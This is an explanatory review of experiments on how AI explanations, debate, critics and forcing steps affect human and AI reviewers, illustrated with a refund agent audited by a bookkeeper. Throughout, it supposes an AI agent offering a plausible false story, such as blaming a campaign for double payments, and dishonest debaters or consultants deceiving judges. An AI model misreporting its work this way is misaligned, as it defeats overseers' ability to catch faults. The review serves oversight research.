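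The screeners worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, or with that recommendation and a written rationale. Each person worked under two of these conditions. They could always read the full proposal, but a timer counted down from two and a half minutes.

A proposal had to meet five criteria. Regular screeners considered three objective: whether the proposal had reached the prototype stage, whether it addressed the challenge and whether it used technology. They considered the other two subjective: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation, including when they had not seen it.

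| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The rationale made a clear difference only in the last row, where it raised agreement by about 12 points. Lane and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and students in this effect, but with 72 experts they could have missed a modest one. These experts also knew how MIT Solve chooses proposals, which is different from knowing whether a clinic or a medical device would work.

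#### Who decided which recommendations were correct

Agreeing with GPT-4 is a mistake only when GPT-4 is wrong, and subjective criteria have no correct answers to check it against. The researchers also set GPT-4's threshold to reject more than half of the proposals, as the organizers wanted, and it rejected 28 of the 48. People working alone passed 68%. In interviews, screeners said they often gave proposals the benefit of the doubt.

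Lane and colleagues therefore compared the decisions with outside experts' judgments, and their conclusion about rationales became less favorable between versions of the paper. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), found that AI recommendations with or without rationales improved decisions compared with people working alone, and that the rationales added no further benefit. The 2026 version, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), found that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales.

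In the newest version, a decision counts as "correct" if it matches the view of an independent expert panel, which had four members according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. Rationales led screeners to reject substantially more proposals that the panel would have advanced, but also to let fewer weak proposals through. Wright quotes the researchers' explanation that the rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice.

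The panel's view is a reasonable standard for a first screening, since the screeners' job is to forward proposals that such experts would want to read. But it doesn't establish which proposals were good the way a biopsy establishes a diagnosis. Nobody knows which rejected proposals would have succeeded, and another panel might have chosen differently.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) concludes from the experiment that the simplest design is to withhold rationales when people screen ideas. That may suit a screener who has the whole proposal, but the refund reviewer has no file to consult, so withholding the agent's explanation would also remove the claims that someone could test.

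### Why the three experiments disagree

#### Access to the evidence

Evidence seems to protect reviewers only when they have the skill to use it. The physicians had a photograph, the radiologists had a scan, and the screeners had the proposal, so all of them could compare the machine's answer with the original material. Access alone therefore cannot explain why the physicians and radiologists seemed to resist better than the screeners. Lay people in the skin experiment also had the photograph, but didn't know how to read it.

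#### Facts and opinions

A scan can show that a diagnosis is wrong, and a screener can check GPT-4's claim that a team has no prototype by looking for one. A judgment that a proposal is not good enough is much harder to disprove, and a fluent paragraph may give a doubtful screener the reasons they lack.

Lane and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this account because they had the same people judge both kinds of criteria in one experiment. They also recorded mouse clicks in most sessions. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on an objective criterion and gave its reasons, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. They may have used the reasons to decide what to check. But screeners chose how much to click, so those who already disagreed may have searched harder for support.

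Another, simpler reason may be that the rationale had much more room to raise agreement on the subjective failures. With the recommendation alone, screeners already agreed with about 80% of the objective failures but only 44% of the subjective ones.

#### Time

Two and a half minutes is very little time to read a proposal, check five criteria and judge a machine's argument. Screeners short of time might well rely on the rationale instead of reading the proposal. That would fit the auditing research, where tight budgets discourage people from looking for another cause. But all three groups had the same timer and took about the same time, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a longer limit would have reduced the effect. None of the three experiments compared short and long time limits.

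#### How often the AI was wrong

The AI was wrong in about 17% of the lay people's cases and 21% of the physicians', while GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in 20% to 35% of the radiologists' cases. Because these error rates affect overall accuracy, how often participants accepted wrong answers is a better measure for comparing the experiments. By that measure, step-by-step explanations neither clearly helped nor clearly harmed radiologists compared with short answers.

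The explanations were also generated differently. GPT-4V wrote the skin explanations to support verdicts another model had already reached, including the wrong ones. GPT-4 produced the diagnoses shown to radiologists together with their explanations, and asking for an explanation may have improved its answers. An organization might get that benefit by having the model reason before it answers, whether or not the reviewer reads the reasoning.

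### An expert without the evidence

None of these experiments tested an expert who could not see the original material. The closest evidence comes from the auditors who judged clients' explanations without access to the ledgers. Even the experienced ones often failed to look for more evidence when an explanation seemed plausible.

Xu, quoted by Columbia DBMI, says experience helped in the skin experiment because an expert can evaluate an explanation against existing knowledge, while for a less experienced person "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". A bookkeeper with 20 years' experience who cannot open the orders is in both positions, because he or she knows a lot about refunds in general but has almost no evidence about this month's refunds except the agent's paragraph.

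The bookkeeper can still use general knowledge to reject a claim that new buyers return 90% of what they order, or to notice that a stated cause is too small to explain the anomaly. But if the agent reports 2,000 returns averaging $20, the total is right and nothing looks unusual. Unlike a radiologist, who could check a comparable claim against the scan, the bookkeeper can't tell whether 2,000 customers returned goods or the agent paid 1,000 claims twice.

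Expertise could make the false story more persuasive, because the bookkeeper has seen campaigns cause returns and can fill in details the agent left out. No experiment has tested this with reviewers who cannot check the explanation. Auditors' distrust of AI specialists would not necessarily protect the bookkeeper, because that distrust applied to warnings rather than reassurances.

In the proposal experiment, written reasons clearly raised agreement only on matters of opinion. This is another reason to ask the agent for figures that the marketing team or the warehouse can confirm, rather than for its opinion on whether the increase is normal.

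## Experiments with a second machine that argues or criticizes

A bookkeeper who cannot open the orders might get help from a second AI model that can. The second model could argue against the refund agent's explanation, which researchers call debate. Or it could simply report any errors it finds, in which case researchers call it a critic.

### How a debate is supposed to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems whose work people cannot judge directly. Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

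Suppose the refund agent blames the sales campaign, and its opponent replies that the warehouse received no extra parcels. The agent says that customers may keep cheap items. The opponent answers that this policy covers only items under $5, while the average refund was $20. The reviewer then has to check one policy and one average instead of 3,000 refunds. A debate can be this short because it follows a single line of argument, on the assumption that the agent gives its best reply at each step.

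With ideal debaters, a judge who can check only simple steps can settle very hard questions. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below a huge number. One debater gives the total and the count for each half of the range, and the other says which half's count is wrong. They keep halving the disputed range until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. About 12 such steps would narrow 3,000 refunds to one, and the reviewer would then need a reliable record of that refund.

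The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to determine whether this holds in a particular setting. They also require that any evidence the debaters reveal be impossible to fake. For example, two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin.

The claim could fail if a dishonest debater makes a long argument whose flaw the opponent cannot locate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this problem and the idea that debate helps only judges with some minimum ability. The evidence on how well models lie is mixed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) first recorded what models believed, because defending a false statement is a lie only if the speaker thinks it is false. The models were more persuasive when they argued for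 what they believed, but in side-by-side comparisons their arguments against their own beliefs were rated higher in quality, particularly in clarity and relevance.

### Consultancy

Researchers measure what an opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this comparison. The consultant has to defend an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. Consultancy is the closest of all these designs to the position of a reviewer who hears one explanation and cannot check it.

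Consultancy is harsher than ordinary use, however, because refund agents are not told to defend a false explanation in half of all months. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people chatted with an unreliable assistant that had no assigned side. They did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without it. Consultancy is therefore better evidence of how often people accept a wrong explanation than of whether an assistant does more harm than good.

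### The first experiments with human judges

The earliest of these experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a long story. Hired writers had written an argument for each answer and picked short passages to support it. Workers were least accurate with only the story and most accurate with the story and the passages, and adding the arguments did not help.

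*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), by the same team, tested whether judges would do better if the writers could reply to each other with counterarguments. Sixteen selected judges now had up to five minutes for each judgment. They chose the right answer about 72% of the time with arguments and 75% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Changing the incentives had a larger effect. When the researchers made it worthwhile for judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, wrong answers fell from about 17% to 14% without arguments and from 21% to 13% with them.

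Michael and colleagues then kept the story from the judges entirely. The 19 participants, most of them experienced competitive debaters, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could quote short pieces of the story, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. When the consultant defended the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. The consultant was right about half the time, so the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges accepted right answers roughly 88% of the time.

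The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy months after they began collecting debates, and the participants changed over that time. The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing, with judges correct in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was less convincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it defended right answers.

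More persuasive models changed this result. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges who could not read the story were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. In separate tests, AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies as the models arguing became more persuasive. If this also holds for people, a reviewer who hears only one explanation will judge less accurately as models become more persuasive.

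*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used AI judges on a wider range of questions, including mathematics, programming and science. Debate beat consultancy in all nine tasks. But where the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, judges did little or no better after a debate than when they answered alone. When the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to normal use, judges were equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong.

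### Contested claims and unfamiliar facts

The judges of these stories had no prior opinion about the answers, but a reviewer may already trust or distrust the agent. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The models could cite reference sources that the judges did not have.

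Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, while it went from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear for people with mainstream views, but the smaller advantage among skeptics could be due to chance. The consultant did the most damage when it contradicted people who were right, about half of whom gave up their correct answer.

In the paper's results, judges accepted the consultant's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. In a debate, one side always defends the right answer and the other the wrong one, so 70.1% accuracy means that judges accepted right answers 70% of the time and wrong ones 30%. Adding an opponent therefore cut false acceptances from 63% to 30%, but raised false rejections from 16% to 30%. The gap between the two acceptance rates grew from 21 points to 40, so judges became better at telling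 right answers from wrong ones as well as more cautious.

The most recent of these experiments also removed the sources, so the AI had no text that the judges lacked. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". About half the judges in each group began with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

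Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves human judgment. The rise is statistically significant, but it may look larger than it is because the two groups started from different scores. A debate that only confused the judges would have moved their score from 41% towards 50%, which is about half of the improvement. The percentages imply 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups this small, guessing would produce a final score as far from 50% as 57.6% about one time in six, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the two final scores about one time in four.

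Combining several judges seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read a debate and counted their independent votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting the groups discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

### How much depends on evidence the judge can verify

Debate beat consultancy by about 9 or 10 percentage points in these four experiments, except in the 2023 comparison with GPT-4. But accuracy was highest where judges could rely on genuine quotations and lowest where they had only the arguments. The last column of the table applies these results to the shop, where a fault causes one in ten overshoots, and shows the chance of a fault after the agent's explanation has won a debate.

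| Experiment | What judges could rely on | Correct after consultancy | Correct after debate | Chance of a fault after a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Verified quotations | 74% | 84% | 2.1% |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | 78% | 88% | 1.5% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Citations to sources they did not have | 60% | 70% | 4.5% |
| Carro and colleagues | Arguments only | 49% | 58% | 7.6% |

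The shop can close a case when the chance of a fault is below 5%. By that standard, a debate with verified quotations, as in Khan's experiment, would clearly be worth holding, because it would save the shop about $280 per case compared with investigating every overshoot. A debate with citations, as in Rahman's, would barely be worth holding, because it would save about $30. At Carro's level of accuracy, the shop should investigate whichever side wins the debate. These figures apply if the reviewer judges as participants did in experiments where each side was equally likely to be right.

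The experiments also differed in their questions, judges and models, so verification may not explain the whole decline. Khan and colleagues tested its effect more directly by varying what the debaters could show an AI judge. Judges did worst with arguments alone, better with arguments and verified quotations, and best with the quotations alone. Any free text helped the debater defending the wrong answer. Similarly, the first result from Parrish and colleagues was that passages from the story helped judges but arguments did not. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did better still when they could read the source.

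These results suggest that much of debate's benefit comes from finding the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates with verified evidence. Without it, they write, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge could not discover this.

But genuine quotations alone don't prevent a judge from being deceived. The human consultants in Michael's experiment quoted more of the story per round than the debaters did, and still deceived judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge never obtained the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. If the refund agent showed only genuine refunds, an opponent with access to the same records could show the double payments.

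*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the human as the one who carries out the checks. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If a false claim has a one-in-five chance of passing each of three independent checks, it has a less than 1% chance of passing all three. Further rounds of argument add no such protection if the reviewer has nothing to check.

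If the shop sets up a debate, the opponent needs access to the orders, and the reviewer needs a way to check what the opponent presents. For example, the payment company could confirm that two payments went to the same customer for the same item. If the opponent only reads the agent's paragraph and suggests that some payments might be duplicates, the reviewer has two competing explanations and no evidence for either.

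### Critics that report errors

A critic can agree with a correct explanation, which a debater would have to oppose. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested critics on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed and defended a solution, and a critic stated whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

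In three of five model pairings, adding the critic reduced the judge's acceptance of wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. The judge rejected about the same share of right solutions as before, so it had become better at telling right from wrong, not just more cautious. A useful criticism gave the judge something to test, such as an input on which the program would fail. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique provided most of the benefit with less computation than a full debate.

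In the other two pairings, the critic didn't help, and it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked the solutions much less often after seeing the critic's response, and only summarized the critic's disagreement. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic needs to know more than the judge and that the judge has to verify the critic's claims. With only five pairings, they can't rule out that the more successful models were simply more capable.

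These judges were machines, but Elasky and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 and 2024 in which models' critiques helped human evaluators find flaws in summaries and computer code. The models also reported problems that did not exist.

How much such false alarms matter depends on how much work they create. Suppose 10% of months have a fault, and a critic objects in 80% of those months and 30% of the others. About three-quarters of its objections would be false alarms. But when it didn't object, the chance of a fault would fall to about 3%, and the shop could close the case. The critic would save work even though most of its objections were wrong. If it objected every month, the reviewer would have to check each objection to learn anything from it.

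The shop could ask its critic to list each refund that the agent appears to have paid twice, with the payment records. A reviewer could then dismiss an invented duplicate in a minute, while following up a general warning that "the campaign may not explain the full increase" could take all afternoon.

### When the judge is a machine too

A machine that makes the shop's decisions as well may be just as easy to persuade as a person, though it has time to read 3,000 refunds. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 AI models as judges of answers to questions about images, including medical scans and charts. Of the 180 answers, 96 were wrong. Each judge saw the image, the question and the answer, sometimes with an explanation that supported the answer. The table converts the paper's average rejection rates into acceptance rates.

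| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 58% | 19 points |
| Plain justification | 87% | 70% | 17 points |
| Reasoning trace | 88% | 71% | 17 points |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 87% | 70% | 17 points |

Explanations made the judges more lenient towards both right and wrong answers, but did not clearly change their ability to tell the two apart. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so it reflected little of this leniency.

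The judges were responding to the content of the explanations. Generic text with no specific content made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. Persuasive language added nothing on average. Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques and found that how persuasive the wording sounded was unrelated to the increase in wrong answers the judges accepted. Marusich and colleagues had similarly found that people relied on neutral explanations at least as much as on pushy ones.

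Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges against accepting wrong ones. On a set of easy questions, they answered 93% correctly on their own, but rejected only 84% of the wrong answers shown without an explanation and 77% of those shown with a persuasive one.

The effect was much larger among open-source models than among commercial ones. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna became more lenient on a second set of images. Cai and colleagues also tried telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves before judging. Both instructions helped on average, but the results varied widely. The conservative instruction raised one model's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by one point.

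Giving an AI judge a debate instead of a single explanation has equally uneven results. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. The accuracy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges that imitated people of different backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

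If the shop uses an AI reviewer, it could have the reviewer examine the orders and record a verdict before seeing the agent's explanation. The reviewer's main advantage over the bookkeeper is that it can read all the orders, but seeing the explanation first may lead it to accept claims that the orders contradict. The shop would also need to test the model it plans to use, counting the faults the model misses separately from the sound months it rejects.

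## Experiments that change the reviewer's procedure

Recording a verdict before reading an explanation is an old idea for human reviewers too. Doctors have long used similar steps, called cognitive forcing functions, to interrupt quick judgments as they make a decision. A doctor might work through a checklist, pause before diagnosing, or have to rule out an alternative first.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

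Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing steps on 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI offered a suggestion with a short explanation, but in a quarter of cases it missed the main source of carbohydrates. Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

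When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its suggestion from the start agreed with it 64% of the time, while people who went through a forcing step agreed 48% of the time. The forcing steps raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People who had no AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time in the same cases, so the forcing steps removed less than half of the harm from the wrong suggestions.

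Accuracy over all cases hardly changed (56% without a forcing step and 57% with one). The AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, so these averages imply that people accepted about 72% of its right suggestions without a forcing step and 67% with one. False rejections therefore rose by about 5 points, while false acceptances fell by 16. If the shop's reviewer changed as much, then over 100 overshoots that included ten faults, the shop would spend a little over $2,000 on four or five more needless investigations and save $16,000 by missing 1.6 fewer faults.

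The three steps had similar effects, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than just waiting. People also tended to do better when the AI's suggestion was wrong if they were using a design they liked and trusted less. An organization that chose its review screen based on reviewers' preferences might therefore choose a worse one.

#### Is a first answer enough?

Later experiments suggest that answering first gives people limited protection against wrong advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered hard reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was wrong half the time. With ordinary advice, people whose first answer differed from the wrong advice switched to it 56% of the time. Only 36% of first answers were right, so many people had little reason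 to stick with theirs.

Yao (2026), in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, also asked people for a first judgment, on whether short news items were true. When an AI then showed them a wrong verdict, their final answer agreed with it about 61% of the time, whether or not the screen highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. That figure includes some people who had held the same wrong view from the start. Revealing the highlights one at a time seemed to lead fewer people to switch to wrong verdicts, but the evidence was weak.

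These results fit the dermatology experiment, in which seeing the AI's answer first or second made no measurable difference to final accuracy. They also suggest a problem for reviewers without access to the evidence. The workers who judged meals could form a view worth defending by looking at the photograph, but a reviewer who writes "probably the campaign" or "probably a fault" before hearing from the refund agent is doing little more than guessing.

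#### Questions about a machine's plan

A forcing step can also direct attention to particular weaknesses. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group first answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered how the result would change if one step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

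People who examined the assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who answered the what-if questions accepted the most. The reported statistics imply a difference of at most 19 percentage points between these two groups. But neither group differed clearly from people who answered no questions, and there was no clear difference between any of the groups in how often they rejected sound drafts. The paper's conclusion that questions about assumptions reduce overreliance therefore depends on comparing them with the what-if questions, which may have increased overreliance.

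In the paper's more elaborate statistical model, by contrast, the odds of a correct judgment were lower after the questions about assumptions than after no questions. The model also reverses the raw difference between faulty and sound drafts, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful.

GPT-4o also wrote the questions about its own plan's assumptions. The shop shouldn't copy this, because an agent that writes its own review questions could leave out the assumption that matters.

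### What it costs to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who accept a machine's wrong answers may be making a choice about effort. A person can do the task alone, check the machine's answer, or accept it without checking. Accepting takes almost no effort, so people will check only if checking is easy enough or a mistake is costly enough. A simple version of the argument is that people check when:

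> chance the answer is wrong × chance a check would reveal it × loss avoided > cost of checking

After a good explanation from the refund agent, the chance of a fault is 8.6%, and a fault would cost the shop $10,000. A check that would catch half of all faults is therefore worth about $430 to the shop, far more than the cost of calling the marketing team. But the reviewer does the checking while the shop bears the loss, so the reviewer may not think the check is worthwhile.

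Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the model in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right about 80% of the time. For some people it also highlighted its route, and when the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

The highlighted route made no measurable difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in small and medium mazes, but it made them do so less often in large mazes, which are hard to solve alone. A written list of moves ("left, up, right") described the same route but was harder to follow, and it helped no more than the suggestion alone. When the researchers colored the part of the route beyond the wall blue, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

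The researchers did not report false rejections separately. But accuracy rose in the large mazes with the highlighted route, so people can't just have been rejecting more of everything.

The result may be less encouraging for written explanations of anomalies. In the maze, the AI's mistake was always visible, because anyone who followed the line would see it cross a wall. A false paragraph about the sales campaign may contain no visible mistake, even if it is easy to read.

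#### Explanations that let people verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the stronger claim that an explanation improves decisions only insofar as it lets the person verify the answer. It compares a good explanation to a route through a maze, which takes a long time to find but little time to check. Most explanations in earlier experiments listed the features that influenced the machine, such as the words in a review or a defendant's age. A person can read such a list without learning whether the answer is right.

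Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from earlier studies. The explanations let people verify the AI's answer in only five, and in all five, people and the AI did better together than either did alone. This also happened in three of the other 24 tasks, but in those three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its stated confidence. The match between verifiability and better joint performance is impressive, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the tasks, and they accept that verifiability is a matter of degree.

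By their argument, it matters less whether an explanation is faithful to the machine's computation. The shop can close the case once the marketing team and the warehouse confirm that the campaign caused the extra refunds, even if the agent's explanation has nothing to do with how the agent approved them.

A failed verification may settle less than a successful one. If the AI's route passes through a wall, that route is wrong, but another may lead to the same exit. Similarly, a sufficiency check can show that the campaign was too small to explain the refunds without showing that the agent made an error.

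A reviewer with no access effectively cannot do a full check, so the cost-benefit model predicts that he or she will accept or reject the explanation based on general trust in the agent, unless the shop provides something the reviewer can check.

### Showing sources instead of explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared showing people an explanation with showing them the evidence behind it. Eighty online workers each judged 20 claims, half of them false, on subjects such as how many spacecraft have visited Neptune. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, both the passages and the explanation, or ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim.

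The table converts the results into how often people agreed with ChatGPT's verdict when it was right and when it was wrong. Some groups had not seen the verdict, so their figures measure only how often they reached the same one.

| Shown with the claim | Agreed with right verdicts | Agreed with wrong verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 51% | 10 points |
| Explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 points |
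| Passages | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% | 30 points |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 44% | 29 points |

Overall accuracy was nearly the same with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), but people accepted more wrong verdicts with explanations and rejected more right ones with passages. They took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. People who had both took 2.7 minutes and gained no clear benefit over passages alone. With only 16 people per group, the smaller differences are uncertain.

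Arguments for and against a verdict made people agree less with it, whether it was right or wrong, as in the study by Palod and colleagues. People could read the arguments without seeing the passages, so this is one of the few procedures tested on readers who lacked the evidence. However, the model that wrote the arguments had the passages.

If the shop's reviewer made the same errors as these people, about 8% of accepted explanations would still hide a fault when the reviewer had only the explanation, and about 6% would when the reviewer had either the passages or the arguments. Both rates are above the 5% at which the shop should investigate.

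#### Links that few people open

A machine can also attach its sources to its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of a language model's responses. The responses varied in whether they were right, included an explanation, and linked to three real and relevant web pages.

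Without links, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78% and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Adding links without an explanation reduced both kinds of error, raising agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowering agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%. With links, people took about 11 seconds longer when the answer was right and about 30 seconds longer when it was wrong. People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot test.

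Participants opened a link in about a quarter of the cases that included links, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the model was wrong, those who opened a link were more accurate than those who didn't (37% against 24%), but they still ended up with its wrong answer 63% of the time. They may also have been more careful to begin with. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so invented or irrelevant links could do harm.

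Explanations also discouraged further questions. When the model's answer was wrong and had no links, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if they saw no explanation, compared with 28% if they saw one. A reviewer who is satisfied by the refund agent's first paragraph may never ask how many new buyers the campaign brought in.

### Looking for contradictions

A reviewer with no access to the evidence can still check whether an explanation contradicts itself. In Kim's experiment, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half.

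People agreed with wrong answers 83% of the time when the explanation was consistent, and still did so 70% of the time when the explanation's own figures disproved the answer. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, and with only three questions, other differences between the questions could explain the gap. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment didn't measure how often people would reject a right answer because its explanation contradicted itself.

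Contradictions also mattered in the study by Si and colleagues. When people who saw only ChatGPT's explanation correctly rejected it, about 41% of the reasons they gave were that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about a man's death and burial false, then gave details that matched the claim.

This check takes little effort and should cause few false rejections if the reviewer asks the agent to clarify before deciding. But it may become less useful as models improve, since the models that Wen and colleagues trained on people's approval learned to stop contradicting themselves.

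### Warnings and signs of uncertainty

Bo and colleagues compared ordinary advice with three modified versions that a developer could produce without giving the user new evidence. The first added a reminder to verify the advice. The second highlighted words the model had generated with less certainty. The third gave the reasoning but left readers to work out the answer.

On the law school questions, the highlighting reduced false acceptances from 56% to 38%, but people also followed right advice less often (down from 66% to 52%). The second change could be due to chance, though it is nearly as large as the first. Hiding the answer reduced false acceptances to 37%, and people again followed right advice less often (58%). In both cases, people seem to have become more cautious in general rather than better at telling right advice from wrong.

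The highlighting may have failed to help because it marked uncertainty about words rather than facts. A model might give "campaign" and "promotion" similar probabilities even when there is little uncertainty that one took place. It might also give an invented number a high probability because that number fits the sentence.

The reminder did better on these questions. False acceptances fell from 56% to 44%, and people followed correct advice slightly more often (71% instead of 66%). This was the only change that clearly improved the balance between the two errors, but it did so in one of several comparisons, and the improvement did not recur when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Like an AI label, an identical reminder on every piece of advice can't show which advice is wrong. It could make people reread the question, but Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore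 it.

In the jar task, hiding the answer mainly made people less likely to follow the advice, whether it was good or bad. They moved towards good advice 67% of the time instead of 91%, and towards bad advice 57% of the time instead of 85%. Hiding the answer also nearly doubled the ratio of the time they spent on the advice to the time they had spent on their own first estimate.

In one of Buçinca's groups, people saw how confident the AI was whenever it was uncertain, but they did no better than people who saw only the explanation. The refund agent's stated confidence would be useful only if the shop had tested how often the agent was wrong at each confidence level.

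### Training auditors to search and weigh evidence

Changing how reviewers think might help where changing the interface does not. Plumlee, Rixom and Rosman (2015), in *Training auditors to perform analytical procedures using metacognitive skills*, worked with junior auditors, who perform analytical procedures less well than managers and partners. They trained the auditors to search for a cause in two stages, first generating possible explanations for the unusual evidence, then evaluating the list and eliminating candidates.

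The first stage should help auditors who stop after thinking of one or two causes. The second gives them a way to shorten the list, which matters because auditors who had to think of many possible misstatements relied more on the client's explanation. Marley found that two memory aids helped auditors propose and select the cause of an unexpected fluctuation.

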